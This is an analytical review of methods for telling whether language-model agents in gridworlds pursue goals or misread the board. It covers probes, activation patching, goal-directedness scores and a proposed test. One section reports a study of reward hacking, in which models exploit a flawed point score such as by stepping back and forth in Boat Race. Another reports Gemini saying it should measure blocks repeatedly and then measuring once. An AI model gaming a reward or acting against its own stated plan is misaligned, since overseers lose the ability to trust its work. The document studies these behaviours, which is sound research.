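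These calculations assume that the format doesn't change the goal, which may be wrong for language models. Smith and colleagues point out that models' beliefs depend heavily on context and that models easily slip into roles. A prose description that sounds like an adventure story might prompt a model to collect the key because that is what adventurers do. If so, the model would read both formats correctly and be able to plan a route to either object, but go to the key in one format and the goal square in the other. An observer would then have to attribute a different goal to the model in each format.

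## Tests of goal pursuit that allow for misreading

Researchers have developed most of the methods needed to tell whether an agent's behavior reflects its goal or a misreading of the board, but they have done so in separate studies. None of these studies changes both the goal and the format in which the agent sees the board.

### Rotated rooms and useless keys

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, tests GPT-OSS-20B's moves and then examines the model's internal representation of the board. The model received each board as a character grid with one token per cell and numbered rows and columns. Its instructions were to reach the goal square in as few steps as possible. The 300 boards ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from open floor to mazes. On average, 97.3% of the model's moves were optimal on the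 smallest boards and 78.7% on the largest.

The researchers then rotated the boards, reflected them, swapped their rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's success rate or its share of optimal moves. They conclude that the model's behavior depends on the task, not on incidental features of the layout.

But this comparison could miss a large bias. Suppose the model moves well along rows and badly along columns. Swapping rows and columns makes a room with a long horizontal route harder and a room with a long vertical route easier. If the random boards include both kinds equally often, the gains and losses cancel out. A better test would measure how much swapping changes the results in each room, for better or worse, and compare this with the difference between two sets of runs on the same board.

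There is some reason to suspect such a bias. Okcu and colleagues measured the same model's preferences on a 9×9 layout before it had written any reasoning. The model gave the move it later chose an average probability of 66% when it moved right, but only 14% when it moved up or down. The layout may explain part of this difference.

Rotating a board also changes the state and leaves the format alone, so the test says nothing about format sensitivity.

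Arghal and colleagues tested a model in rooms with a useless key and no door. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves led toward the key. But only about 3% of its moves were wrong, and the study doesn't report how many of those would have led toward the same cell if it had been empty.

Some other rooms had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference between the routes. But it may have had a preference unrelated to the key, such as for moving right. The researchers could check this because they ran the same rooms without the key, but they don't report how often the model took the same route in those runs.

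They suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The prompt may also have contributed, because even in rooms without doors it included an explanation of how keys open doors and an instruction to fetch the key first if a door blocked the path. Removing that text would show how much of the attraction to keys came from the prompt.

### How much a decoded map explains

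Arghal and colleagues also tested whether the model's wrong moves made sense given its internal representation of the board. They trained a probe on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. Given a cell's coordinates, the probe predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They repeated this for every cell to produce a map of the board.

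The probe identified about 70% of the cells in the maps correctly and often marked several neighboring cells as the agent or the goal. Its best guess for either position was, on average, less than two steps off.

The researchers then calculated the optimal moves on each decoded map. These are their results in percent, where a wall density of 1 means a maze with no loops:

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the map |
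|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| 1.0 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Averaged over the five board sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers infer that a substantial share of failures come from an inaccurate picture of the board rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

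This figure should be compared with how often a wrong move would fit a map by chance. A map from an unrelated board would fit about 25% of moves in a maze, where only one of the four moves is optimal, and nearly 50% in an open room, where two moves usually are. The actual decoded maps did better than these chance rates, especially on boards with few walls.

A fairer comparison would use equally inaccurate maps whose errors are unrelated to the model's current beliefs. Suppose the goal is three cells to the right of the agent in an open room, so that only moving right is optimal. If the map puts the goal one row too high, moving up also becomes optimal. Small random errors like this would make some wrong moves look optimal even if the model never used the map. The researchers could measure this effect by applying the position errors from other boards to this one. They don't report such a test,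 so it is unclear how much of the 57.9% would remain.

At every board size, the model's moves fit the true grid at least slightly better than they fit the decoded map. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit the map better. The published figures imply that on 7×7 boards, about 1 move in 100 was optimal only on the map, while 8 or 9 were optimal only on the true grid. On 15×15 boards, each figure was about 13 in 100.

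The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred map to one position for the agent and one for the goal. When they considered three to ten candidate positions, the maps fit more moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates make it easier for any move to fit. If each of three independent maps accepted half of all moves at random, 87.5% of moves would fit at least one of them.

The researchers also used activation patching to test whether changing the model's activations changes its move. They ran the model on two boards that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

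Replacing all the activations for the grid is much like showing the model a different board, so it doesn't test whether the model uses the decoded map. The probe decodes that map from tokens after the grid, and the model can still attend to the grid itself while it reasons. It may never use the information the probe found.

Some of the blur may also come from the probe. When Okcu and colleagues asked the same model whether neighboring cells were blocked, it answered correctly for all four directions on 15 boards. Probes of its activations were 73% to 100% accurate, depending on the direction and on whether the model had finished reasoning.

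### Scoring an agent against its own abilities

Another approach is to test an agent's abilities separately and ask whether it uses them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

*G = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)*

Here *R_agent* is the agent's average score, *R_random* is the score from choosing actions at random, and *R_able* is the score the agent would get if it made full use of its abilities. An agent that makes full use of limited abilities can therefore score 1 without solving the task perfectly.

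In one of their tasks, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. In a separate test, the researchers asked the model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The height of its towers gave them *R_able*.

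Most models fell short of this standard. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went on to measure each one once. The length of the conversation didn't generally explain the shortfall, because Gemini models usually did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

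A test of goal-directedness could allow for misreading, because the ability to read the board can be tested separately. Suppose an agent reaches the goal square in 50% of runs, random moves reach it in 10%, and the agent reaches it in 90% when given a correct description of the board. On a scale where 10% success scores 0 and 90% scores 1, the agent's goal-directedness is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.5.

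Now suppose the agent reads only 60% of boards correctly and does no better than random on the rest. Full use of its abilities would then give a success rate of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 10%, or 58%. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 10)/(58 − 10), or 0.83, so most of the apparent lack of effort came from misreading.

This assumes that the agent tries its best in the separate tests. If it answers questions about the board carelessly, the experimenter will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

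Everitt and colleagues point out that the score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A low score could mean that an agent made little effort or that it pursued something else, such as the key.

### Games with no stated objective

Inferring an agent's goal is even harder when the agent has to guess the rules. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games for studying unsafe behavior. Some of these games award points that differ from a hidden score, which measures what the designers want. The researchers interpret high points with a low hidden score as reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploits a flaw in the scoring.

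The prompt showed the grid, identified the model as the letter A, and listed the four moves. It didn't state an objective or explain any other symbol. The researchers wanted to prevent models from recognizing the games and imitating safe behavior. But the printed prompts list only past observations and actions, not points, so it is unclear how a model would know what earned points.

Çağatan and Zhao looked through recorded games and report that the models correctly identified symbols such as L for lava. They didn't test this systematically, and their examples include several errors. In one game, GPT-5-mini miscounted its column, decided it had passed the lava and walked up into it. The grid showed where the lava was, so this is a clear misreading.

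In another game, Qwen3-235B-Thinking took the letter I for an item to collect, but it marked a tile that could shut the agent down. The model walked straight onto the tile, which earned it an almost perfect hidden score for not resisting interruption. Çağatan and Zhao recognize that this apparent safety was an accident. The prompt didn't explain the symbol, so this wasn't strictly a misreading.

The researchers also tested whether stating the objective would help. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but can earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told, so the researchers conclude that the missing objective wasn't the main problem. However, the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so much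 of the weaker model's apparent reward hacking may have been uncertainty about what to do.

### How a record of past play changes strategy

A description can change an agent's strategy even when nothing suggests that the agent misread it. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. They instructed each agent to maximize its own payoff by keeping its travel costs low.

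On two of the routes, drivers lost a fixed 210 points, plus 10 points for every driver on that route's congested road. A third route, the bridge, used both congested roads and avoided the fixed losses. With 18 drivers, a congested road never took more than 180 points from each driver, which was less than the fixed loss of 210, so the bridge was always the best choice for an individual. But if everyone took it, each driver lost 360 points, compared with 300 if they split evenly between the other two routes.

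The researchers varied how the prompt described earlier rounds. It contained either the full conversation or a summary, and it reported either the agent's payoff or its regret, meaning how much more it could have earned with the best route. The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the bridge, on average:

| Record of past rounds | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, own payoff | 4.74 | 10.88 |
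| Everyone's routes, own regret | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Own route and payoff | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Own route and regret | 17.52 | 17.71 |

Some of these records contain different information. But the two summaries with everyone's routes give an agent the same information, because an agent that knows the costs and everyone's routes can calculate both its payoff and its regret. Reporting regret instead of payoff still raised the average number of agents on the bridge from 10.88 to 17.36.

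An observer who saw only the runs in which agents received the full conversation with payoffs might conclude that the agents were cooperating, because most stayed off the bridge. The same model would look selfish in the runs where agents received a summary with regret. The agents' written reasoning suggests a simpler explanation. According to Goodyear and colleagues, agents given the full conversation often considered only the latest round, and agents shown everyone's routes sometimes drew the wrong conclusions from them.

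The agents may have read every number correctly, so questions about the record might have revealed nothing unusual. The experimenters found the effect only because they varied the format.

### Crossing goals with formats

These methods can be combined into one test. Suppose we want to know whether an agent values keys for their own sake. In the 5×5 room, visiting the key on the way to the goal square takes 13 steps instead of seven, so an agent that only wants to reach the goal square should ignore it. The test could work as follows:

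1. Write many such rooms as character grids, coordinate lists and complete prose. Use a program to check that it can rebuild the same state from each version.
2. In separate queries, ask the model about each board in each format. The questions should cover what matters for its moves, such as which neighboring cells are blocked and where the key and goal are.
3. Tell the model to reach the goal square in some runs and the key in others. This shows whether it can read and plan well enough to reach either object in each format.
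4. Now always tell it to reach the goal square. Put a useless key in half of the rooms and a stone in the same cell in the other half, and count how often the agent visits that cell.
5. Repeat some of these runs with a correct description of the state added to the prompt.

Scores on the comprehension questions should be compared with a simple baseline. Okcu and colleagues took 33 boards where GPT-OSS-20B had failed and asked it, in separate yes-or-no questions, whether a key was directly above, below, left or right of the agent. The model's single most likely answer was correct for 67.4% of the questions. Answering "no" every time would score at least 75%, since the key can be on at most one side. The most common of ten sampled answers was correct for 97.0% of the questions, so the result depends heavily on how the experimenter collects the answers.

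The experimenter should report results for all boards, and separately for those that the model reads correctly in every format. If the experimenter simply discarded the boards that the model misreads, the remaining boards would probably be easier, and they would differ between formats.

The correct description in step 5 should give facts without suggesting a route. One option is to add the model's own answers to the comprehension questions, with any mistakes corrected. Other runs can include the uncorrected answers for comparison. The two prompts differ only where the model was wrong, so any difference in behavior comes from the corrections. A map generated by a program would be riskier, since a perfect map made one model do worse in BabyAI.

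Correcting the prompt may not be enough if the model makes a new mistake while it reasons. Okcu and colleagues paired each board with the start of reasoning about a different board. The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the move it had originally chosen for the board. An experimenter could therefore also correct a false statement in the model's reasoning and let it continue from there.

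### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two agents each play 100 rooms under every condition. All the numbers below are invented. They show the percentage of runs in which the agent visits the cell with the key or the stone:

| Observation | Agent A: key | Agent A: stone | Agent A: difference | Agent B: key | Agent B: stone | Agent B: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character grid | 40 | 10 | 30 | 42 | 12 | 30 |
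| Coordinate list | 36 | 8 | 28 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| Prose | 38 | 9 | 29 | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Grid with the model's own answers | 39 | 9 | 30 | 41 | 11 | 30 |
| Grid with corrected answers | 37 | 7 | 30 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Both agents seem equally attracted to keys when tested only with character grids. Agent A is still attracted to keys in the other formats and when it has the correct facts, as we would expect if it values keys. Agent B loses this attraction in the other formats and when we correct its answers, so it probably misreads the grid, for example by taking K for the goal.

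If the difference were 30 points in all three formats but disappeared with corrected answers, the agent would probably be making the same mistake in every format. If the difference appeared only with character grids and remained after the corrections, the format might have changed the agent's goal or strategy, as the record of past rounds did in the routing game, or the agent might have gotten a fact wrong that the questions didn't cover.

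The test also needs enough rooms to estimate the gap between formats precisely. For Agent B, the difference is 29 points larger with grids than with coordinates, with a standard error of about 7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For Agent A, the gap between the two formats is 2 points, with a standard error of about 8. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −14 to 18 points, so these results don't show that the attraction is equally strong in both formats. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 1,000 rooms per condition.

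### What the design misses

The design can misclassify a goal that depends on a symbol. An agent attracted to the letter K would look like Agent B, because the letter disappears when the format changes, even if the agent reads every board correctly. The comprehension questions and corrected answers would help tell the two apart, since giving the agent facts it already knows shouldn't remove the attraction.

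An agent attracted to the word "key" would look like Agent A, because the word appears in the prose, the coordinate list and the legend of the grid. The experimenter could test for this by renaming the objects so that, in some rooms, a "lamp" opens doors and a "key" does nothing. If the agent kept visiting whatever was called a key, it would be responding to the name and not to what the object can do.

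Because the model answers the comprehension questions in a separate query, it may also have believed something different when it moved.

The design assumes that the whole board is visible. When Arghal and colleagues hid the cells that the agent hadn't yet seen, both GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced their steps unnecessarily and walked toward known dead ends. Their reasoning focused on the current position and largely ignored past moves. If part of the board is hidden, the experimenter would also have to test the agent's memory, because an agent that returns to a corridor after forgetting it is a dead end can appear to want something inside it.
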